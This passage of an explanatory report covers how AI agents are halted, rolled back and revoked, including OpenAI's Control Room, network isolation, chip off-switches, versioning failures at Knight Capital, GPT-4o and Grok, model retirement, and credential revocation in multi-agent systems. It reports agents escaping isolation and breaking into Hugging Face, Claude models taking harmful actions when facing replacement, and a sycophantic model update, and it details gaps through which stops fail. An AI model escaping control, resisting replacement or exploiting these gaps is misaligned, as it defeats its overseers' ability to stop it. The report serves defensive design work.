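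OpenAI put the check in the engines that run the models rather than in the research code. Many teams write the research code and change it often, so with a check there, each team would have to include it and keep it working. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers such code unsuitable for critical protections. The engines are far fewer and more uniform. Every research job needs a model's output, so a check in the engines works even when the job's own code is broken.

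The check constrains only engines that perform it. Diario TI reports that OpenAI therefore uses both ordinary programs and AI agents to search continuously for engines started without Control Room or with the check disabled. Someone could start such an engine by accident or as sabotage.

#### Where the 35 seconds come from

OpenAI says it takes at most 35 seconds from when Control Room receives a stop order until the job can make no further progress. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* attributes the delay to a cache, which stores recent answers so the system doesn't have to work them out again. OpenAI uses a cache for permissions because its research generates so many requests.

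In a simplified model, a job makes 100 requests a second and an engine can reuse each permission for 35 seconds. Control Room then has to answer one query instead of 3,500 in that time. But if somebody stops the job just after the engine has stored a permission, the engine will keep serving the job for almost 35 seconds.

If the stop order arrives at a random moment, one engine will take half the maximum on average, or 17.5 seconds. A job spread over several engines continues until the last stored permission expires. If there are n engines, each with its own permission expiring at an independent random moment within a lifetime L, the average wait is

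L × n/(n + 1)

With nine engines and a lifetime of 35 seconds, that comes to 31.5 seconds. The typical delay for a large job is therefore close to the maximum.

OpenAI says it is working to reduce the figure to zero. Control Room could, for example, notify the engines as soon as it receives a stop order. Because a message can get lost, permissions that expire on their own would still be useful as a backup.

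#### What happens when Control Room fails

Control Room fails closed. If it breaks or someone disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers. According to Diario TI, this already applied to every research job that used a frontier model (one of OpenAI's most capable) when OpenAI announced the system, and the company expected to cover the remaining research jobs within days.

The drawback is that a fault in one service can halt all of the company's model research. A laboratory can accept that because an interrupted experiment rarely hurts anyone. An AI system that helped run a power grid would need another means of control ready to take over before its engines could safely reject every request.

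#### What Control Room leaves running

Control Room stops a job from receiving model output, but the research code keeps running. If that code has already started another program at the model's request, that program can continue without the model, and staff have to end it separately.

The system also does not cover the models that OpenAI serves to its customers. Raj reports that the company considers that infrastructure more centralised already and has other tools for taking models down there. Diario TI points out that OpenAI has not said how quickly those tools work. OpenAI also has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many of those stops were false alarms, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Outsiders can therefore judge the system's design better than its performance.

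#### Lifting a stop

Ending a pause carelessly can cause a new failure. OpenAI described one such outage, unrelated to model misbehavior, on its public status page. An automatic safeguard had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computers to models, while other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took several inference engines out of service, which disrupted many of the company's models for about 30 minutes.

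The same thing could happen at the hospital if the block on the ordering tool stored orders instead of rejecting them. Lifting the block would then send every stored order to the supplier. In factories, the ISO rule on resets guards against this. A software pause needs an equivalent safeguard, such as discarding the queued actions or having someone check each one.

### Cutting off the network

Blocking a network connection keeps an agent away from outside services even if the agent controls the computer it runs on. The agent can still work inside the network boundary, where it might damage files or use up computing time. Cutting the connection can also prevent responders from monitoring the agent or sending stop orders if these travel over the same link, so responders need a separate path for both.

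*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a broad stop that OpenAI imposed after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI first paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of executing code, then reviewed the paused jobs one by one. By August 18, a significant number had still not resumed. A broad stop is quick to impose because nobody has to identify the faulty job first, but someone still has to do so before the legitimate work can restart.

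OpenAI then made isolation permanent. As OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains, the company now trains its most capable models without live internet access. It uses three barriers:

- Sandboxes restrict what a model is allowed to do.
- Virtual machines, which are simulated computers, separate a job from the physical computer beneath it.
- Network perimeters cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

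OpenAI designed its network controls so that breaking into one job or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

Unlike an emergency disconnection, permanent isolation does not depend on anybody noticing a problem. It is practical for training but impractical for much commercial work. The hospital's agent, for example, has to reach the supplier's site to do its job, so the hospital can at most block every other destination in advance.

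### Switches in hardware

Every control described so far relies on computers running their software correctly. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports a talk in which Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, objected to this assumption. He said that much safety work assumes the hardware is secure and someone can pull the plug, and that he wanted to make sure of both. His proposals included kill switches in clusters of AI chips, sensors that detect abnormal behaviour, and protected ways of running code on the chips.

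Cutting the power is the simplest hardware stop. It does not depend on any software on the machine, provided that the power switch is not controlled by software an agent can reach. But it also halts everything else on the machine, destroys unsaved work and does not affect copies of the agent elsewhere.

James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a switch inside the chip. Each chip would need a valid licence to operate, and would contain thousands of small, independent circuits, called security blocks, that check for one. A block generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs a licence containing that number with a secret key. The block checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify licences but cannot create them. Each licence includes a new random number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The authority turns the chip off by refusing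 to issue another licence.

The design uses many blocks to resist physical tampering, since someone who defeated one would still face all the others. Petrie's blocks use standard circuit components, so existing factories could make them, but they are designed for future chips and cannot be added to those already in data centres.

A licence also resembles the cached permission in Control Room, since the chip can keep working until its current allowance runs out, so a stop could take a day if licences lasted a day. Shorter licences would stop chips faster, but they would also disable working chips sooner if those chips lost their connection to the authority. A chip that checks only its licence also cannot distinguish a harmful job from a harmless one. Licences therefore suit slow decisions, such as disabling stolen chips, much better than halting one agent in the middle of a task.

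The strongest disagreement about hardware switches is over who would control them. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, opposed building them into chips, arguing that a permanent control that the owner doesn't hold would give hackers and hostile governments a single weakness to exploit. He contrasted such a control with software that lets owners disable their own lost phones. His objection applies to Petrie's licensing authority but much less to a data centre's control over its own power supply. According to The Indian Express, several companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, have since developed kill switches or other controls for AI.

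### Attacks on the switch

An attacker can disable a kill switch so that a dangerous system keeps running, or trigger it so that a useful one stops. The Triton malware of 2017 showed that both risks are real. It targeted the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which served only to shut the plant down if conditions became dangerous.

The security firm FireEye described the attack in *Attackers Deploy New ICS Attack Framework "TRITON"* (2017). The intruders gained access to a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers, and tried to reprogram the controllers. Some controllers detected an inconsistency in their own code and shut the plant down, which led the owner to investigate. FireEye judged that the intruders had triggered the shutdown by accident while preparing to cause physical damage.

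The controllers failed closed, which probably prevented something worse but also let the intruders halt a working plant. Anyone who could disable Control Room could likewise stop OpenAI's research, but disabling it would not let them keep a terminated job running.

Requiring several people to approve a stop would make malicious triggering harder, at the cost of making a genuine stop less certain. Suppose three officers each hold a key. Each has a 90% chance of being reachable within five minutes, and an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing each key. If all these chances are independent, the results are:

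| Keys needed to stop | Chance that enough officers respond in time | Chance that an attacker can trigger a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.9% | 3.0% |
| Any two | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

Where an unnecessary stop does little harm, as in most research, one key should be enough to stop the system. Restarting can require more keys, because a delay in restarting is usually less dangerous than a delay in stopping. The case for requiring two keys to stop is stronger when halting the system could injure people.

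The attacker may also be the AI system that the switch is meant to control. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. OpenAI has reduced the number of permanent permissions held by accounts in its research environment, which leaves any intruder less to take over. OpenAI says it also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape their isolation. These tests can reveal a weakness before an agent exploits it outside a test, but a more capable model may find one that the current models missed.

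### How long a stop takes

A kill switch begins to act only after somebody or something has noticed a problem and decided to use it. The full time to stop is therefore

T = detection + decision + propagation

Propagation is the time a stop order takes to work, and Control Room's 35 seconds cover only this part of the total delay. An agent that acts r times a second takes r × T actions if it halts after T seconds. At two actions a second, it takes 70 actions during a 35-second delay and 3,600 during a 30-minute review.

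OpenAI published targets for the other two parts in August 2026. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If each stage took its full time, the same imaginary agent would act as follows:

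| Stage | Time | Actions at two a second |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing the alert | 30 minutes | 3,600 |
| Deciding whether to pause | 30 minutes | 3,600 |
| Propagating the stop | 35 seconds | 70 |
| Total | 60 minutes 35 seconds | 7,270 |

Eliminating the propagation delay would prevent less than 1% of those actions. People can also take longer than the target time to decide. Diario TI reports that in a training incident in September 2026, the run continued for two and a half hours after the alert.

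People often respond to announcements of faster kill switches by saying that detection is harder, and these figures support them. CIOL points out that Control Room's stopping time is measured only from when the stop order arrives, which leaves out detection. Before July 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run that used tools. A problem in an unmonitored run can go undetected indefinitely.

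OpenAI has since widened its monitoring. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI reviewers, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. It also acknowledges that the monitoring is less reliable when a model's written reasoning leaves out what the model is about to do.

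OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Even after a full 30-minute review, staff would have had over 29 hours left before the break-in. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what kind of incident the system had to find, and a replay cannot show how agents would have behaved under the new monitoring.

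The number of actions an agent takes is only a rough guide to the harm. The harm depends mostly on whether the stop comes before an action that is serious or hard to undo. One agent could take thousands of harmless steps over 30 hours, while another could delete a database with its first command. A stop triggered by detection would come too late to prevent the deletion, so the operator has to block such commands in advance or require approval for them.

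For less drastic actions, an operator can save time by letting the monitor trigger the stop automatically. Control Room allows this, but false alarms limit its use. Suppose a company runs 10,000 jobs a day, and 10 of them misbehave. Its monitor catches 90% of the bad jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It will flag 9 bad jobs and about 100 good ones, so roughly 11 of every 12 automatic stops will interrupt legitimate work.

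Automatic stops could still be worthwhile. Let p be the probability that a flagged job is bad, H the harm that a bad job would do during a human review, and C the cost of pausing a good job for that long. Pausing at once is better on average when

pH > (1 − p)C

In the example, p is 9/109, so H must be more than about 11 times C. A pause causes little disruption, so many security alerts would meet that condition. Shutting the job down is more disruptive because its work is lost, so it needs stronger evidence.

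Throttling is useful when even a pause would be too disruptive. If the monitor immediately limited the suspect agent to one action a minute, the agent would take 30 actions during a half-hour review, instead of 3,600 at full speed. Throttling doesn't help when an agent acts rarely. The hospital's agent placed only three orders between Tuesday and Thursday, so a limit of one an hour would have prevented none of them. A quicker check on unusual orders would have helped far more.

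## How versions are recorded, released and withdrawn

Once the hospital has blocked its agent's ordering tool, it needs an earlier version of the agent to return to. Returning to it is easy only if the hospital recorded the whole version, tested it, and can still obtain every part.

### What a version record must hold

A complete record lets an operator set the system up again and see the same behaviour. For most agents, that takes seven entries.

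| Entry | What to record | How it can change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact model identifier, or a hash if the operator holds the file | The developer points a general name at a newer model |
| Instructions | The full text that reaches the model | Another program adds a line |
| Tools and permissions | Each tool's description and code, and what it may do without approval | The supplier alters its order form |
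| Retrieval data | A dated copy of the documents that the system looks up | Somebody edits the catalogue |
| Memory | A checkpoint | The agent writes a note |
| Safety filters | The version and threshold of each filter | The developer retrains a classifier |
| Sampling settings | The settings that control randomness in the output | The developer changes a default |

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives customers who build agents a shorter list of what to version. *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* covers instructions, tool permissions and the limits on what an agent may decide alone. Each version should carry a number, an author, a description of the change and a link to its test results. The list omits memory, so a hospital that followed it exactly would have no record of the false note about gloves.

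Sampling settings are easy to overlook, but they can matter a great deal. A language model gives every possible next token a score, z, and the inference engine turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the model is choosing between two quantities to write in an order, and the correct "4" scores two points higher than the mistaken "40". The model writes "40" about 12% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 2% of the time at 0.5. An operator who restored everything except the temperature could therefore see several times as many wrong orders.

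Some developers no longer let customers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 2026 version of the company's API rejects any request that sets it. Customers can still compare model versions, but they have to run each test many times and record how often it fails.

### Combinations that nobody tested

Restoring one part of a version can be worse than restoring nothing. Suppose the hospital's order tool originally took a number of boxes and converted it to cartons of ten. An update removes the conversion, so the tool now takes cartons, and new instructions tell the agent to divide by ten before ordering. If the hospital needs 400 boxes, it receives:

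| | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 400 boxes | 4,000 boxes |
| New instructions | 40 boxes | 400 boxes |

The hospital tested only the two matching pairs. If someone dislikes the new wording and restores only the old instructions, the next delivery will be ten times too large, even though each part worked in the version it came from. Two versions of each of the seven entries make 128 (2⁷) combinations, and a team has usually tested two of them.

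A mixture of this kind cost the American stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. The software was a trading program that did not use AI. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight stopped using a router feature called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not check whether Power Peg still worked.

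In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. The new code was supposed to replace the old code on all eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. The same setting therefore activated the new feature on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

When the programme began on August 1, the eighth server kept sending orders to the market because it did not register that it had already filled them. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked. Incoming orders still carried the reused setting, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

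Knight had restored its old code, but incoming orders could now switch on Power Peg, which none would have done before August. Knight also had no procedure for halting the router, which kept trading while staff searched for the fault. If they had disconnected the router first, their wrong guess about the cause would have lost Knight much less money. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the incident.

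### Releasing a new version in stages

A careful release begins with pinning, which means specifying an exact version so that the system does not update itself. For example, customers could request Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by a name with or without the date 20251101. Anthropic's newer models have only undated names. A name can serve as a version number only if the developer always uses it for the same weights, and even then it pins only one of the seven entries.

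The next step is shadow running, in which the new version receives copies of real tasks and the operator records the actions it requests without carrying them out. The hospital could compare a week of proposed orders with the ones its current agent placed. The test is safe but incomplete, because an agent's second step usually depends on the result of its first. If the new version requests an order the program never sends, nobody learns how it would have handled the supplier's reply.

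The operator then gives the new version a small share of real work. AWS recommends starting with 5–10%. If a fault affects a fraction q of tasks, the chance that it appears at least once in n tasks is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose a company handles 10,000 tasks a day, and a new version fails badly on one in 1,000. If the new version gets 5% of the tasks, it handles 500 a day, so the fault has a 39% chance of appearing on the first day and a 78% chance within three days. A full release would reveal the fault almost at once but would cause about ten bad failures a day. The hospital's agent places so few orders that a trial on a small share of them might reveal no faults for months, so the hospital would have to rely more on tests and on human approval of early orders.

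Giving a new version a small share of the work limits the harm only if it is kept separate from the old version. If both write to one memory, a false note by the new version will mislead the old one too. The early stages must also use the part that changed. Knight installed its code over several days, but the programme that used it began only on August 1, so the earlier stages could not reveal the fault.

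Before the release, the operator should decide what result will trigger a rollback. Suppose the current version fails on 2% of tasks, or about 10 in 500. If the operator rolls back at 20 failures in 500 tasks, an equally good new version will trigger a needless rollback about three times in 1,000. A version that fails on 5% of tasks will trigger one about 87% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more bad versions but also reject more good ones.

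The operator also needs to choose which version to restore. AWS advises designating a baseline that the team knows to be good, because the version before the faulty one may be only an hour old. It recommends automating the rollback, completing it in under five minutes and rehearsing it every quarter. Rehearsal is sound advice, since a procedure that nobody has run may not work, but AWS gives no measurements to support the five-minute target or the quarterly interval. It also sells products tied to these recommendations.

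### What OpenAI's tests missed

Staged release protects users only if the operator measures the behaviour that could harm them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that did well on standard tests. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

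The users' approval was weak evidence because people often like being flattered. Under a rollback threshold based on their ratings, the fault would have counted as an improvement. OpenAI's update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. Untested combinations of changes can therefore arise inside a model's weights as well as between the parts of a system.

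OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had recognised the problem. Late that night it changed the model's instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because it was trying to keep the service stable. Free users got the earlier version back before paying users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

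AWS's five-minute target applies to changes in an agent's instructions and other settings, which are small files. Replacing the weights behind a service as large as ChatGPT is a much bigger job, so OpenAI's two-step response made sense, although it meant briefly serving the new weights with instructions the company had little time to test.

Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or poor personality, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the ratings look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions before release.

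### Changes to Grok's instructions

Instructions are quick to change as well as to restore. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or a picture of a dog. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and restored the earlier text, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

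Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever changed Grok's instructions got around xAI's existing review process. xAI promised to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, monitor Grok's answers around the clock and publish the instructions so that the public could see every change.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. This time xAI traced the cause to an update of a program that prepared Grok's input. The update had added old instructions, including one not to fear offending "people who are politically correct" and another to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. In threads that already contained hate speech, Grok produced more of it. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific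 behavior'* (2025). xAI said in its statement, which *Groks instructies* reproduces in full, that the underlying model had not changed.

As at Knight, a change had reactivated old material that the company no longer meant to use. xAI experimented with the instructions to find the lines responsible, then deleted the whole added set and replayed the posts that had triggered the problem. Deleting instructions and code when they go out of use would remove this risk, provided that a copy stays in the version record, where no running program can load it.

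The published instructions would not have helped an outsider diagnose the fault. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that the line about political correctness does not appear in the published history, which xAI updated by hand. A reliable record requires the running system to log the complete input as it goes to the model.

An earlier episode suggests that restoring the instructions may not restore the behaviour. In February 2025, xAI removed a change to Grok's instructions that had shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump from being named as leading sources of misinformation. In tests that April, Grok still gave softened answers. The Decoder suspects that xAI was using other controls, such as further training, but the material Grok looked up may have changed instead. Without a full version record, outsiders cannot tell which explanation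 is right.

### When the earlier version is no safer

A baseline is known to be good only as far as it has been tested. Knight's old code had been defective for seven years before anyone switched it on. OpenAI restored a version of GPT-4o whose responses it described as more balanced, but it had released that version without a specific test for sycophancy that could have measured the difference.

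An earlier version may also lack a security fix. For instance, restoring Claude Fable 5 as it was before its withdrawal in June 2026 would bring back a weakness that, according to Perez, Anthropic fixed with a new classifier. An operator who needs the old behaviour can keep the new classifier and restore the other parts, but that combination is again untested. It is safer to build and test the combination in advance, make it the new baseline, and mark the vulnerable version as not to be restored.

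Nor does restoring a version undo what the agent has already done outside the system, which a later section covers.

### Retired and preserved models

An operator can restore a hosted model only while its developer still offers it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail after retirement. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, fourteen months after the date in the model's name. A company whose baseline used Sonnet 4.5 could no longer restore that baseline, even with complete records. It should have tested a replacement and designated a new baseline during the notice period.

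Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic says it does not keep every model available because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

Anthropic preserves retired models partly because some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and because researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic hopes that preserving models will make retirement less likely to provoke such behavior. It also thinks models may have morally relevant preferences about being retired, though it considers this speculative. It interviews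 each model before retirement and records any preferences, but does not promise to act on them.

Preserving a model's weights makes it possible to bring the model back, but customers cannot use it in the meantime. The commitment also does not mention the filters, instructions or inference engine that shaped the model's behaviour in use, and the weights alone might not reproduce that behaviour. Anthropic has gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat service and to others on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company does not promise the same for every model.

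### Deleting a model

Regulators sometimes require a company to destroy a model so that nobody can restore it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a 2024 paper on removing information from AI models, calls this algorithmic disgorgement and distinguishes it from the narrower remedy of removing particular training data.

A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that took effect in 2021 required the photo storage company Everalbum to delete models. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which contains the proposed terms, covered any model that Everalbum developed even partly from the facial or other biometric data of people who used its Ever app. It gave the company 90 days to destroy these models and confirm their destruction in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. A year later, the company, by then called Paravision, reported that it had submitted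 the required statements on time, but its public report gives no technical evidence of the deletion.

A company's sworn statement that it has deleted a model is some evidence of deletion, because the FTC can demand records and interview staff, and lying under oath is a crime. But no inspection of the company's computers can establish that no copy exists elsewhere. An auditor could compare the hash of a model in use with that of the deleted one, but the hashes would not match if the weights had been slightly altered, and the auditor would miss a copy on a disconnected drive. Good versioning makes deletion harder because each backup is another copy to destroy, though it also gives an honest company a list of where the copies are.

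Removing the influence of particular data without destroying the model is known as machine unlearning. One check that *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes compares the altered weights, w′, with those of a reference model, w_r, that never saw the data. The model passes if the difference between them is small enough:

d(w′, w_r) < ε

Here d measures the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is a threshold that the auditor chooses. The reference model is expensive because it must be trained without the data, and avoiding that expense is a main reason for unlearning. The threshold is also hard to set. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* notes that changing the order of the training examples changes the weights, so two models that never saw the data will still differ.

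Other checks test whether a model's output reveals that a particular record was in its training data. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) warns that a model can pass because unlearning destroyed everything it had learned, including what it was supposed to keep, so an auditor also has to test its performance on the remaining data. Comparing the weights from before and after unlearning can also reveal which records the company removed, even when the final model alone does not. A regulator may need the earlier version to check the deletion, but anyone else who obtains it could use it to identify the people who asked for their data to be deleted.

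*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) defines precisely what a company must do to honour a deletion request. The definition covers only companies that are honestly trying to comply, so it does not remove the need for trust.

Copies that have left the company are even harder to delete. In February 2024, a federal court approved a settlement between the FTC and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete its customers' images and any models derived from them. Within 60 days, Rite Aid also had to identify everyone outside government who had received the images or models, instruct them to delete their copies and demand written confirmation.

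That procedure depends on knowing who has a copy. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download cannot recall them, because it has no complete list of recipients and they can pass the weights on.

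## Why stopping is harder when an agent acts across many systems

The hospital's agent was easy to halt because it did all its work through one program on one server. Suppose the hospital replaces it with a larger system. A parent agent plans the week's purchasing, then starts three sub-agents and directs their work. One compares prices, one places orders with suppliers, and one books deliveries with a haulage firm. The sub-agents run on a cloud company's machines, so they may keep running even if the IT department ends the parent's program on the hospital's server.

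### What outlives the parent

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use the word "carrier" for anything that can keep an agent's authority alive after its own process ends. The hospital's new system has several:

| Carrier | In the hospital's system | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent | The ordering agent, still working through its list | The hospital or the cloud company |
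| Delegated credential | The delivery agent's token for the haulage firm's site | The token's issuer or the haulage firm |
| Queued message | An order waiting for the supplier's software to read it | The supplier |
| Scheduled job | A glove order set for the next morning | Whoever runs the scheduler |
| Copy | A second ordering agent, started automatically at a busy time | The cloud company or the hospital |
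| Another company's work | Goods that the supplier has reserved and will ship | The supplier |

Killing a process can also start new work. Many cloud services automatically restart a program that ends unexpectedly. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. A hospital might want a standby program like this to order essentials whenever the purchasing agent's signal stops. If the standby program reads the same false note about gloves, halting the agent will trigger another bad order.

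Zhu and Wang examine three signs of progress that operators can easily mistake for proof that everything has stopped. A cancellation notice shows only that a service accepted the request to cancel. MCP and A2A, the two main protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, do not guarantee that the underlying work has ended. A process exit shows only that one process ended. Revoking a token means that its issuer no longer accepts it, but other credentials derived from it may still work. The hospital could see all three signs while a queued message was still turning a reservation into a shipment.

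The same problem can arise inside a single program. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six popular frameworks, which are ready-made software for building orchestrating programs. The tests used small programs without a model and logged when each action took effect. Five frameworks could pause for human approval before an action. In all five, a second action from the same step went ahead while the first was paused, so a person who then rejected the plan could not prevent that second action. Khan also found actions that took effect after a framework had reported a cancellation or a timeout.

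When Khan connected live models, an action went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, which avoided the problem, so it is probably rarer in everyday use. Khan's remedy is to send every action through a separate program that refuses actions after a stop. This prevented every failure in the tests and added about a millisecond per change. Like a feature flag, the program has no effect on actions that don't go through it.

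### Why nobody can stop the whole system

Perez argues that the developer, the organisation deploying an agent and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it. In the hospital's case, the developer could stop its model from producing output. The agents would stop planning, but the next morning's order would still go out because the scheduler doesn't need a model to send it. A sub-agent that used another developer's model would also keep running.

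The hospital can stop the parent agent and delete its own scheduled jobs, but it can't remove a message from the supplier's queue. The cloud company can turn off the sub-agents' machines, but it may not know which of the hospital's programs belong to the purchasing system. Turning off all of them might also interrupt access to patient records. Even if the supplier closed the hospital's account, the delivery agent could keep booking lorries.

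The information needed to decide whether to stop an agent is also divided. A storekeeper sees too many gloves, the supplier sees a valid order, and the developer sees a request for text. Perez compares this with a railway, where a passenger may notice the danger, the driver applies the brakes, and controllers have to manage the trains behind. Railway rules connect these people, but Perez finds no similar arrangement for agents. A later section covers who has the legal power to order a stop.

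### Cancelling credentials along a chain

If a service checks a token with the issuer at every request, revoking the token takes effect at once. A self-contained token avoids this online check because it contains its permissions, expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. The service can verify the signature itself and will normally accept the token until it expires, even if the issuer has revoked it.

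Self-contained tokens keep working when the issuer's system is down. If services check tokens online instead, then during an outage each service must either refuse legitimate requests or accept some that it can't verify. A common compromise is to send services a list of cancelled tokens. How quickly a cancelled token stops working then depends on how often they update the list.

Delegation can lengthen the delay. Suppose the hospital gives the parent a one-hour token at noon and then decides not to renew it. Just before 1:00 p.m., the parent issues a one-hour token to a sub-agent. Just before 2:00 p.m., the sub-agent issues one to an agent of its own, which can then work until almost 3:00 p.m. With a token lifetime L and d levels of delegation, access can last for up to

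d × L

A rule that no token may outlast the one it came from brings the limit back to L.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* applies a similar rule to permissions. Each agent in a chain can pass on only some of its own authority, so the last agent's authority is whatever all the links have in common:

A = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Each C is the set of unexpired permissions at one link. Suppose a manager may buy anything, the parent agent may buy medical supplies, and the sub-agent may buy gloves. The sub-agent's authority then covers only gloves, and removing the parent's permission would leave the sub-agent with no authority at all. But the service must recalculate this authority at each request, because a self-contained token would still list the old permission.

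*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another design, in which a parent agent must regularly prove that it is still running. If the proofs stop, the credentials of the agents below it expire. If services accepted proofs up to 60 seconds old, the hospital's sub-agents would lose access within about a minute of the parent stopping, and nobody would need to find them first. However, a broken network connection would look the same as a stopped parent, so it would halt healthy work too.

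Even an immediate revocation takes time to spread. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated a bank with ten agents and three levels of delegation, where messages took ten time steps to arrive. With the fastest revocation method, an average of about 15 operations still went through before the revocation reached every agent.

#### When a revocation only appears complete

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when a revocation gets only part of the way. They set up two receivers, each forwarding revocations to its own four gateways, which are programs that check an agent's requests before passing them to its tools. They then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still stored the revocation and confirmed its arrival, but its gateways kept using their cached permissions. Those gateways let through 112 of the 225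 test requests, and all 112 took effect.

The result was identical in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of machines. When the link worked, no requests got through. The experiment shows that a confirmation of receipt is poor evidence that activity has stopped. It can't show how common such faults are, because the team decided in advance to send 112 requests through the disconnected gateways. In a further test, an agent chose its own next steps after the revocation. With the link cut, 145 of its actions took effect, compared with none when the link worked.

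Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only if the issuer has recorded it, every gateway has confirmed that it is enforcing the revocation, and separate records show that no forbidden action took effect during a set period. They prove that receipts alone can't establish this, because two systems could have identical receipts even if every gateway had updated in one and a gateway had failed to update in the other.

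#### Cancelling everything derived from one authority

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that ties each agent to a legally responsible person or organisation. Revoking one authority would invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. The hospital could then withdraw the parent's authority without first tracing its three sub-agents. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that some participants will remain outside their framework and leave its empirical testing to future work.

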